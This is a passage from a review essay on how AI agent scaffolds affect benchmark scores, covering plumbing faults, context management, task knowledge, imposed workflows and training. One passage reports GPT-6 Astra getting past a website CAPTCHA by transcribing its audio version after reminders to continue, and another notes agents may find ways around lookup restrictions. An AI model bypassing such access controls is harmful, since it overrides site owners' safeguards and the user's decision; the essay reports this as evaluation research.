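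The small models usually failed by giving up or never starting, and rarely by producing wrong answers. In the three scaffolds other than Mingbird, the smallest model stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had at least 90 minutes. Mingbird checks the files in the working directory and doesn't let the model finish if the checks fail. When Wang and Huang turned off five of the six interventions of this kind, the score on tasks they hadn't used to design Mingbird fell by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the prompt didn't close the gap.

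A stronger model does this checking for itself, which would explain why it needs the scaffold less. But Goose and OpenCode are elaborate scaffolds too, and they did badly with these models. Wang and Huang point out that both were designed for large models with long context windows. A weak model needs particular kinds of help, which a more elaborate scaffold may not provide. Wang and Huang also wrote the tasks and the scoring program. They leave open how Mingbird's advantage changes as models grow.

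*Harness-Zero* (2026) shows a similar contrast on a chemistry task in which the agent must find substances that react to make a given molecule. A specialised scaffold in ordinary code raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 33% in mini-SWE-agent to 58%, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's from 16% to 48%. Another design had a second copy of the model review each step and rewrite it if needed. Without extra guidance, this lowered the Qwen model's score to 12%, and even with guidance for the task it reached only 36%. Because the reviewer relies on the model's own judgement, this kind of scaffold can help strong models more than weak ones.

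Weak models also gained most in *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents or code. Qwen3.8-27B gained 38.5 points from its best scaffold and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8. But Pham and colleagues measured these gains against a model that reads everything in one go with no tools, and they counted mini-SWE-agent as a scaffold, so the comparison shows the value of having any loop. Qwen also started at 0%, which left it far more room to gain than a model that starts at 60%.

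The best scaffold differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 68.0% in mini-SWE-agent and 40.5% in OpenCode, while OpenCode was the best scaffold for Qwen.

### From advantage to handicap

In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that preset scaffolds help weak models and hold back strong ones. Their scaffold gives the model a shell, a memory it manages itself, and a meter. The model sets its own time limit for each command and decides what to remove from its history. They report that the prompt is about 200 words long and prescribes no workflow.

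Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each running its own developer's frontier model. Freehand scored higher in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average, and cost 49% less. With lower-tier models, the native scaffolds did better.

This reversal would be stronger evidence than a shrinking gap, because scores near 100% can shrink a gap towards zero but can't reverse it. The most likely source of bias is that the researchers built one of the competing scaffolds and may have refined it on frontier models, which would make it less suitable for weaker ones.

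Freehand also beat a scaffold that had only a shell but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits, so even a scaffold this simple can restrict a strong model. Mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit on commands in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is one such restriction.

Workloft's *The harness that decides least wins* (2026) describes a quick test of the idea with Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and Claude Opus 5.5. Workloft built one scaffold with a preset workflow and four tools and another with only a shell, a memory file and a meter, and ran eight tasks twice with each model in each scaffold. The minimal scaffold passed all 32 runs and the preset one passed 29. All three failures were on one task, a 35-second build that exceeded the preset scaffold's 20-second limit. Workloft didn't find the reversal with Haiku, but both models passed every other task in both scaffolds, so the preset workflow couldn't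 have improved the results.

### Scores near the ceiling

As scores approach 100%, a scaffold can add fewer points, so its measured advantage will shrink even if it helps just as much on the tasks that are still difficult.

An odds ratio is one way to allow for this. The odds of success are the number of tasks solved divided by the number failed, so a score of 50% has odds of 1 and a score of 90% has odds of 9. A scaffold that always multiplies the odds by 1.5 would raise a score of 50% to 60%, 90% to about 93%, and 97% to about 98%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 3 and then about 1, while the odds ratio stays at 1.5.

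The next table gives both measures for some of the pairs already described. The results within each pair come from the same benchmark, but the benchmarks differ between groups of rows.

| Model | Scaffolds | Sparse | Elaborate | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | shell, SWE-agent | 11.0% | 18.0% | 7.0 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands | 52.8% | 66.4% | 13.6 | 1.77 |
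| Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands | 64.9% | 70.4% | 5.5 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Terminus-2, Codex | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminus-2, Codex | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code | 93.1% | 95.1% | 2.0 | 1.44 |

Both the gap and the odds ratio fall from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 and from GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain those two drops. Claude Opus 5.5's gap is half of GPT-5.4's in points, but its odds ratio is higher. The interval for its gap runs from about 0 to 4 points, which corresponds to an odds ratio from about 1 to more than 2, so the scaffold might add nothing for Opus 5.5, or it might help as much as SWE-agent helped GPT-4 Turbo.

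SWE-bench Verified reached this ceiling within months. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison listed the top bare-loop scores, led by Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8%. On 1 September, Vals AI's ranking for the benchmark had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent and seven other models above 93%.

### Remembered answers and faulty tests

A model that saw a bug's fix during training can reproduce it with any scaffold. Newer models are more likely to have trained on the benchmark, so this contamination shrinks the scaffold's measured advantage for them, even if scaffolds would still help them with new bugs.

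OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for this reason and because of faulty tests. Its audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that models often failed, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contained errors. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's run, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI found to have faulty tests. Some of those passes could be legitimate, since a correct solution may happen to match what the test requires, but it would be surprising if memory played no part.

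Agents in a bare shell can also look up the real fix during a run, which would raise the bare loop's score. CAIS hid the project's version history and blocked GitHub before measuring the gaps for GPT-5.4, so those figures should be less affected. However, CAIS warns that stronger models may find other ways around these restrictions.

Newer kinds of task offer a partial check, because models have had less chance to train on them. Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison on ProgramBench, where the agent writes a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, and on GitTaskBench, where it uses a repository's code to complete a practical job. Stronger models gained more from OpenCode on both. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used it consistently well.

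Measuring the gap in percentage points could also explain part of this. A scaffold that multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 raises a score of 5% by only about 2 points, so on a very hard benchmark the gap in points grows as models improve, then shrinks as scores approach the ceiling. The samples were also small, with 70 tasks from ProgramBench and 54 from GitTaskBench, but Hu and colleagues ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks for the two strongest models. Claude Code scored 9.5 points above mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.6 points above it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

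## Where does the choice of scaffold still change the score?

In several experiments from 2026, the same model's score differed by 20 points or more between two scaffolds. These gaps are as large as those from 2024, and some involve the year's strongest models, so a tester who picks the wrong scaffold can badly misjudge a model. In many of these cases, the simpler scaffold did better or the worse one had a fault that a few lines of code would fix, so the gaps aren't evidence that elaborate scaffolds beat bare loops.

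The causes fall into four kinds:

- Plumbing faults: defects in how the scaffold carries commands, errors and answers between the model and the computer.
- Context management: what the model can still see once its history is too long to send in full.
- Task knowledge: information about a particular kind of task that someone has written into the scaffold.
- Imposed workflow: an order of work, or an extra step such as a review, that the scaffold makes the model follow.

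### Sixty-six pairings of model and scaffold

The strongest evidence that the choice matters comes from *Finding the Right Fit* by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built PatchPilot. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks and added two native scaffolds, for 66 configurations in total. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench, with 120 general terminal jobs; ALE-CLI, with 99 professional jobs from Agents' Last Exam; and a selection of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. One of the scaffolds was a coding agent with seven tools that they built with openJiuwen, a framework for building agents.

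The table shows the share of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each pairing solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | – |

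Claude Opus 5 scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with OpenHands but 30 points lower with Pi.

Part of this reversal could be due to chance, because each pairing had only one counted run per task. On 63 tasks, even a 15-point gap can happen by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to Pi, but it could explain GPT-6 Astra's 11-point rise, which is a difference of seven tasks, and Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands.

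The best scaffold also varied by benchmark for four of the five models. Some of that variation is noise too, since GLM-5.3's best scaffold on Terminal-Bench 4 led by a single task. The exception, Kimi K3, is stronger evidence that the scaffold matters, because it did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. Compared with the next-best scaffold on each benchmark, openJiuwen did better on 55 tasks and worse on 27.

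Models did not reliably score higher with their own developer's scaffold. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra.

More elaborate scaffolds didn't score higher either. DeepSeek Harness has 26 tools by default and Pi has four. Averaged over the five models, DeepSeek Harness came last on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, and Pi came last on Terminal-Bench 4. openJiuwen had the best average on all three benchmarks, with planning, memory and sub-agents switched off. None of these scaffolds is quite a bare loop, though, since even Pi has separate tools for reading and editing files.

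### Failures that never reach the model

Li and colleagues read ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in two scaffolds. They found 192 signs of trouble that the model could have acted on, such as an error message or a failed test. The model responded to 180 of them unprompted. In 133 cases it diagnosed the problem or wrote a targeted fix, and it succeeded in 116 of those. These models can usually repair their own mistakes when they see them, so a scaffold that hides a failure does a lot of damage.

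They traced much of the damage to three defaults:

- Pi's shell has no time limit unless the model sets one. On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, 34 Pi runs got stuck in a final command that never returned.
- OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This stopped 55 runs, and 48 of them were Kimi K3 repeating an edit command with a required part missing. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. On one task Kimi had finished its design, sent the same malformed edit four times, and lost the run with no code written. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.
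- Pi also ends the run when a reply hits the limit on output length. OpenHands continues, and openJiuwen asks the model to carry on with its partial reasoning intact. It did this in 100 runs, and 48 of them went on to score above zero.

One image-editing task shows how much a missing time limit can matter. Kimi K3 had to move a text box in a picture, and in both Pi and openJiuwen it chose GIMP, an image editor that can run from the command line. Its script left out the closing instruction, `(gimp-quit 0)`. Without that line, GIMP finishes the edit and then waits indefinitely for more input.

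In Pi, this was the model's first use of GIMP. Neither the model nor the scaffold had set a time limit, so the command never returned and the model received nothing more. The run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file.

In openJiuwen, the model's first two attempts crashed. The model saw the error messages, moved its script into a file and simplified it. The third attempt hung in the same way, but openJiuwen's shell stops waiting after 300 seconds and reports the timeout. The model then worked out that the script never called `gimp-quit`, found the picture GIMP had written, and checked it pixel by pixel. The run passed in 11 minutes, partly because the command happened to save its output before it hung.

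The same mistake led to a pass in one scaffold and a fail in the other because of a command timeout, which even a simple scaffold can have. Mini-SWE-agent, which is simpler than Pi, had a 30-second limit on every command in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, so it would have reported the hang. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in Pi, which helps explain why it did well there. The published counts of stuck and cut-off runs are totals for all five models, so they don't show how much of Claude's 27-point drop came from each problem.

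### Patches that could not be applied

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, on 350 bug fixes in eight groups of programming languages. Averaged over three runs with GLM 5.1, OpenClaw solved 19.3% of them through a "bare adapter" and 71.2% through a "full adapter", a gap of 52 points.

Both tests used the same scaffold, OpenClaw, but with different adapters, the layer that connects the scaffold to the benchmark. With the bare adapter, the model had to type its fix as a patch, a format in which every line number and every line of surrounding code must match the original. The grading program couldn't apply the patch in 69.1% of cases. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the testing program generated the patch from the changes, and this type of failure occurred in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

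In the bare version, about 63% of the patches that applied were correct, much closer to the full adapter's 71.2%. The comparison is rough because those patches may have been for easier bugs, but most of the 52-point gap came from how the agent submitted its answer. A bare loop in which the model edits files through the shell doesn't have this problem.

Zheng and colleagues also compared seven scaffolds through the full adapter, with three models and three runs of each combination, which gives better evidence of real differences in design. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model, scores ranged from 38.5% in GenericAgent, which is built to use few tokens, to 62.8% in Hermes. GenericAgent also came last with the other two models, about 10 points behind Hermes each time. Its results count against lean designs, but nanobot, which is built around a compact Python loop, trailed Hermes by 10.3 points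 with Qwen 3.6-flash, 4.4 with GLM 5.1 and only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the strongest model.

### Facts the agent can't look up again

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules an agent must discover by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation runs it in two scaffolds, Standard and Provider Adapter. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in Standard and 99.9% in Provider Adapter on the same games.

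The two scaffolds differ in what they let the model remember. Standard keeps a plain-text record of what the model saw and its visible replies, without its private reasoning, and drops the oldest turns when the context window fills up. Its prompt includes a sentence inviting the model to repeat in its replies anything it may need later. Provider Adapter uses the model developer's conversation format, which sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it. It replaces old turns with a summary and doesn't invite the model to take notes.

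In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) examined the difference between the two scaffolds one component at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The gap between the scaffolds on those games was 63 points.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 0% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 86% |
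| Summarised | No | No | 43% |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 100% |

Notes and returned reasoning both seem to preserve what the model has worked out. Once the scaffold summarised old turns, a single sentence about notes recovered most of the benefit of the developer's own format. These figures rest on one counted run per game in each version, and the share for returned reasoning depends on a single run. The breakdown may also differ for GPT-6 Astra.

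A second experiment shows that a short memory does harm when the model can't look up what it has lost. Lencevicius wrote 200 short simulated episodes in which the agent sees a fact early on and needs it later. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna got every episode right when the scaffold kept the full history. When the scaffold kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, the fact had dropped out by the time the model needed it. The model still got every episode right if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 of 200 if it couldn't, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, with 200 right when it could look the fact up and none when it couldn't.

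Forgetting lowers the score a lot in ARC-AGI-3 but only a little in bug fixing, probably because a programming agent can reread a forgotten file from disk. In a game, the rules the agent has worked out exist only in its own earlier reasoning, and if the scaffold discards that reasoning, the agent has to discover them again.

With GPT-6 Luna, dropping old turns cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as keeping the full history, even though it sent fewer tokens. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed, and dropping old turns loses that discount because it keeps changing the start of the history.

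Good context management can therefore be worth dozens of points on a long interactive task, and it can be quite simple. Keeping the full history worked best in the simulated episodes, and mini-SWE-agent already does that. Once the history outgrows the context window, though, a scaffold that summarises it has an advantage. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, describes a much more elaborate system from Symbolica AI. Its coordinating agent leaves the playing to sub-agents, which return short summaries so that the coordinator's own history stays small. The system solved all three public games, but three games can't show whether the sub-agents did better than plain summaries would have.

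### Planners, raters and reminders

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, makes the best case for imposed workflows. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or reading files. Starace preregistered the study, which means he published his predictions and methods before collecting data. He compared three scaffolds:

- a plain ReAct loop
- one in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the steps and a rater reviews progress
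- one in which the model writes a plan first and then carries it out in a fresh session

He ran five models three times on each of 139 questions.

On GAIA's level 2 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% in the ReAct loop. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds at that level was 26 points for Haiku 4.5, 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Opus 4.7, so the choice of scaffold mattered about as much for the strongest model as for the weakest. On the easier level 1 tasks, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, which matches Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

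The 28 points are less certain than they look because the scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser but no search tool or text editor, while the other two had search and an editor but no browser. On questions about facts on the web, a search tool could easily help more than a planner. Starace acknowledges that the comparison measures the loop and the tools together.

A software fault also crashed many of the Claude models' runs in the two structured scaffolds. Starace leaves those runs out and gets a gap of 28 points for Opus, but counting them as failures cuts it to 14. The fault occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the crashed runs may have involved harder questions than average, in which case leaving them out overstates the structured scaffolds' scores. Finally, Starace planned to turn on the models' reasoning modes but left them off because of the cost.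 A separate planning step may matter more to a model that can't reason at length before it acts.

The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them with each other is fairer. Opus did about equally well in both. Haiku scored 22.6% at the easier level when it had to write its plan first, about 23 points below its best scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at the harder level with the same plan-first design, scoring 86.0%. The rater gave neither Gemini nor GPT-5.5 a clear advantage over the ReAct loop, so the planner and rater helped only the Claude models, and perhaps only because of the tools that came with them.

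Li and colleagues' records also cast doubt on whether generic reminders help. openJiuwen asks the model to check every requirement again before it lets a run end. It did this on 54 of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the reminder didn't decide the outcome in any of the pairs that Li and colleagues read closely. In one pair, Kimi had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of its design, found no difference and declared the output perfect. When openJiuwen asked it to check again, it repeated the comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

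A reminder can also raise a score in a way that users may not want. On one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep programs out. In Pi, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. The Pi and DeepSeek Harness runs ended with a score of zero. But openJiuwen sends a standard reminder to continue when a model stops without marking the task complete. After two of these reminders, GPT-6 Astra installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the test and finished the task.

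### Scaffolds that a program improves

Experiments with programs that rewrite a scaffold automatically, like the ones that helped on long games, are useful here because many of them start from a bare loop and measure how much each addition changes the score.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a scaffold that gave GPT-5.4 only a shell. It solved 69.7% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, ahead of OpenCode (47.2%) and Terminus-2 (62.9%) and slightly behind Codex (71.9%). Ten rounds of automatic editing raised the score to 77.0%. They then added each part of the improved scaffold separately to the original, including its middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps, such as a check that starts when the model tries to finish.

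| Added to the shell-only scaffold | All 89 tasks | 30 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The most valuable part was the memory, which consists of 12 lessons from earlier attempts, such as how to lay out a software package. The system prompt, 79 lines of general advice on how to work, lowered the score. On the hardest tasks the memory alone did better than the complete scaffold, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the other parts made the agent spend its turns on repeated checks. Each task is worth only 1.1 points, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance. Still, the pattern fits a change Barbaste and colleagues found between releases of eight scaffolds one quarter apart, in which developers were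 moving rules of behaviour out of the prompt and into configuration.

The gain from 69.7% to 77.0% probably overstates the general improvement, because the program tuned the scaffold on the same 89 tasks used to measure it, and 77.0% is the best of ten rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, which the program had not seen, the tuned scaffold scored 75.6% and the shell-only one 75.2%, a difference of about two tasks in 500, though the tuned scaffold used 12% fewer tokens. The tuned scaffold also raised the scores of three other companies' models on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5.1 to 10.1 points. This shows that the changes help other models, but the scaffold had been tuned on those same tasks.

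In *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), one agent edited another, which ran on the older and weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The editing agent could run eight full evaluations but couldn't see the final test tasks. On three benchmarks that depend on tools, including GAIA, the best editing agents improved scores by about 8–9% on average, but scores hardly changed on two benchmarks of mathematics and science questions. Ursekar and colleagues conclude that these agents can add and refine tools but can't yet improve the model's own reasoning. The editing agents mostly rewrote prompts and seldom changed the program's structure, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much a very different structure could add.

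*Harness-Zero* comes closest to separating knowledge from machinery. It tested two strong models on spreadsheet work, on AppWorld (tasks that span several simulated apps) and on the same chemistry task as in its tests of smaller models. All the test tasks were separate from the ones used to develop the scaffolds. Each model ran in four set-ups:

- mini-SWE-agent
- a specialised scaffold developed automatically for that kind of work
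- mini-SWE-agent with a second agent that reviewed each step and could rewrite it
- the same reviewer, with the specialised scaffold's knowledge to consult

| Task and model | mini-SWE-agent | Specialised scaffold | Reviewer only | Reviewer with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
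| AppWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.0% | 91.1% | 76.8% | 89.3% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Chemistry, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0% | 56.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 66.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| Average | 68.6% | 78.1% | 69.2% | 81.1% |

On chemistry, even GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points higher with the specialised scaffold. With 100 test problems, that gap would be hard to attribute to chance even if half the problems had different results under the two scaffolds. This is the clearest case of a strong model doing much better with more than a bare loop.

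The last two columns show why. A second agent that reviewed every step added an average of only 0.6 points by itself, but 12.5 with the specialised knowledge. Both versions still ran every action through mini-SWE-agent's single shell tool, so the model didn't need the specialised scaffold's own tools to get the benefit.

### Which kinds favour an elaborate scaffold

The four kinds of cause give different answers, and several cases from other experiments belong here too.

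| Kind | Examples | Does it favour elaborate scaffolds? |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbing fault | Pi's missing time limit, OpenHands' stuck detector, OpenCode's handling of cut-off replies, typed patches in Claw-SWE-Bench | No. Scaffolds of every size have such faults, and most are cheap to fix |
| Context management | The two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds | Yes, if the history outgrows the window and the agent can't look up what it lost |
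| Task knowledge | Chemistry in *Harness-Zero*, the memory in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, scaffolds rewritten for long games | Yes, even for strong models, if the work is unfamiliar |
| Imposed workflow | Starace's planners and raters, Mingbird's checks, fixed time limits in the scaffolds that Freehand beat | Often for weak models, seldom for strong ones |

Implementation faults account for some of the largest gaps, and they can hurt elaborate scaffolds as well as simple ones. OpenCode, for example, scored 9 points below mini-SWE-agent with one Qwen model because of such a fault. A larger scaffold has more places where faults can go unnoticed, but it may also have had more users to find them.

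Some cases belong to two kinds. Mingbird doesn't let a small model stop until its files pass a check. This is a workflow, but the checks also contain knowledge of what the finished files should look like. Starace's gap is between scaffolds that differ in both workflow and tools. If the tools account for most of it, no strong evidence remains that an imposed workflow helps a strong model, and METR's result for GPT-5 in Triframe is inconclusive.

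Task knowledge does improve scores, but it doesn't require an elaborate scaffold. Lin and colleagues' 12 lessons are text, which a bare loop could read from a file. The knowledge may not have to stay in the scaffold, either. *Harness-Zero* used the reviewer's corrections as training examples for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and then removed both the reviewer and the specialised scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent alone, the model's average across the three kinds of work rose from 23.3% to 44.3%. The untrained model averaged 41.7% with the specialised scaffold.

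## Has the room for improvement moved from scaffolds into training?

If strong models gain little from elaborate scaffolds, training may now do the work that scaffolds used to do. That explanation can mean three different things:

- Absorption: training taught the model to do what the scaffold did, such as planning, checking its work and recovering from errors, so the scaffold became redundant.
- Fitting: training made the model good at using particular interfaces, and a bare loop happens to be one of them.
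- Untapped training: the model could do better, but no scaffold will get it there, only more training.

They predict different results:

| Reading | After a switch to an unfamiliar scaffold | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | The score hardly changes | Gains appear in every scaffold |
| Fitting | The score falls | Gains appear mainly in the scaffold used for training |
| Untapped training | The score hardly changes | The score rises well above what the best scaffold achieved |

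All three could be true of the same model. They are hard to test on the strongest models because outsiders can't retrain those models. Nearly all the experiments below used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

### How reinforcement learning could replace a scaffold

Many of these experiments use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. In its simplest form, the method then calculates:

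```
advantage = reward − average reward of the group
```

Training makes the text the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text in the other attempts less likely.

In the paging bug example, when the `sed` edit silently fails, the model reruns its check, notices the failure and repairs it in three of eight attempts. In the other five, it submits without rerunning the check. The average reward is 0.375, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.625 and each failed one −0.375.

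The model learns very little from one task, because the update reinforces everything it wrote in the three good attempts, including remarks that had nothing to do with success. Over thousands of tasks, the effects of the irrelevant remarks should roughly cancel out and the habit of checking should remain. A model with that habit no longer needs a scaffold that makes it check.

The update also reinforces the exact form of the commands in the successful attempts. The method doesn't separate the habit of checking from the habit of writing commands in this scaffold's format, so one training run can produce both absorption and fitting.

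A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, because all the advantages are then zero. The model has to show a useful behaviour occasionally before training can make it common.

### What a model takes over from its scaffold

A scaffold can help with that last problem during training. In *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), models first attempted each task in an ordinary scaffold. If every attempt failed, the model tried again in modified versions of the scaffold, each designed to fix a particular kind of failure, and trained on those attempts instead. These models did substantially better in the ordinary scaffold than models that had trained only there. The benefit of the modified scaffolds carried over into the model, as absorption predicts.

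Zhang and colleagues also found that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with a modified scaffold than with the ordinary one at first, but worse after more training. The model seems to have outgrown the modified scaffold's help, though the same pattern could appear if it had practised more in the ordinary scaffold and fitted to it.

Some kinds of help carry over better than others. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on bug fixes in mini-SWE-agent. A stronger model wrote hints for the training tasks, and the researchers removed the hints before testing. They compared three kinds of hint, and their scores are averages over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro:

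| Training in mini-SWE-agent | Average score without hints |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.1% |
| GRPO, no hints | 35.3% |
| GRPO with general repair advice | 34.1% |
| GRPO with hints that nearly gave the answer | 32.7% |
| GRPO with an explanation of why a kind of repair works | 38.3% |

The near-answers raised the model's success rate during training, but the trained model did worse than one trained with no hints. They cut the length of its attempts by 41%, and Tang and colleagues think the model missed practice at finding the faulty code and working out the change. The explanations left that work to the model. Plain GRPO had twice as many training attempts as the versions with hints, which makes the 3-point gain from the explanations more impressive.

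Tools carried over less well. In the full version of the experiment, another model kept rewriting the scaffold's tools and automatic reminders during training, and the average score reached 44.9%. Removing those tools at test time lowered the score by up to 7.7 points. The trained model had also started running fewer tests before submitting, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. In response, the rewriting model changed the tool that prepares the patch so that it ran the tests itself. So reinforcement learning doesn't reliably teach a model to check its work, despite what the paging example might suggest.

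Training a model inside a specialised scaffold and then taking the scaffold away can fail to improve it at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an attempt at this on planning how to make a molecule, where the score was 12% both before and after training. The model kept calling tools that only the scaffold had until it ran out of turns. *Harness-Zero* avoided this problem by giving the model no tools beyond the shell.

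Other things a scaffold provides can't move into the model. In *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026) used a scaffold that reports the agent's location, what it is carrying and where it has been, and warns it when it repeats a failed action. Their analysis suggests that the trained model learned to respond to failure without relying on the warnings, but still read its current situation from the scaffold. Training can teach a model how to respond to failed actions in general, but not which cupboard it opened two minutes ago. The large gaps on ARC-AGI-3 came from losing this kind of information.

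### The bitter lesson and its limits

Many people expect training to absorb the work of scaffolds because of *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argued that general methods that can make use of growing computing power eventually beat systems built around researchers' own knowledge. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, he argues, the built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

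Scaffolds fit this pattern quite well. Agentless, which hard-coded its designers' idea of how to fix a bug, beat the open-source agents of 2024. Two years later, strong models trained on many tasks work out their own order of steps, and Malena's models searched for better solutions all day without a search tree.

But Sutton names both learning and search as methods that make good use of computing power. A scaffold that runs many attempts and tests each one is doing search, so his argument counts against hand-written workflows more than against scaffolds in general.

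His lesson is also about the long run. He accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which is what matters to someone choosing a scaffold this year. *Harness-Zero*'s specialised chemistry scaffold clearly helped even GPT-5.6 Sol, so a chemist could benefit from it now, though a later model might not need it.

Training also depends on feedback. Bug fixes come with tests that produce a reward automatically, which may be why training has made so much progress there. Work whose quality is hard to score provides less feedback. More computing power also won't give a model facts about a company's private systems, so someone has to put them into the context.

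### Knowing the task and knowing the interface

The best evidence on fitting comes from *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani et al., 2026), which tests whether a model can gain or lose task competence and interface competence separately.

Most of the experiments use distillation, training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reproduce the successful runs of a larger one, Qwen3-32B. Each run shows both how to solve a task and how to act through one scaffold, so ordinary distillation teaches the two together.

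They invented a method called harness rehearsal to teach only the interface. They rewrote each training task so that the instructions gave the solution, and the model only had to carry it out. An instruction might be to list a folder's files, take the first name that doesn't begin with a dot, and create a file with that name in its title. The model learns how to call the tools and use what they return, but not how to decide which calls a problem needs. To teach the task without the interface, they used successful runs from other scaffolds.

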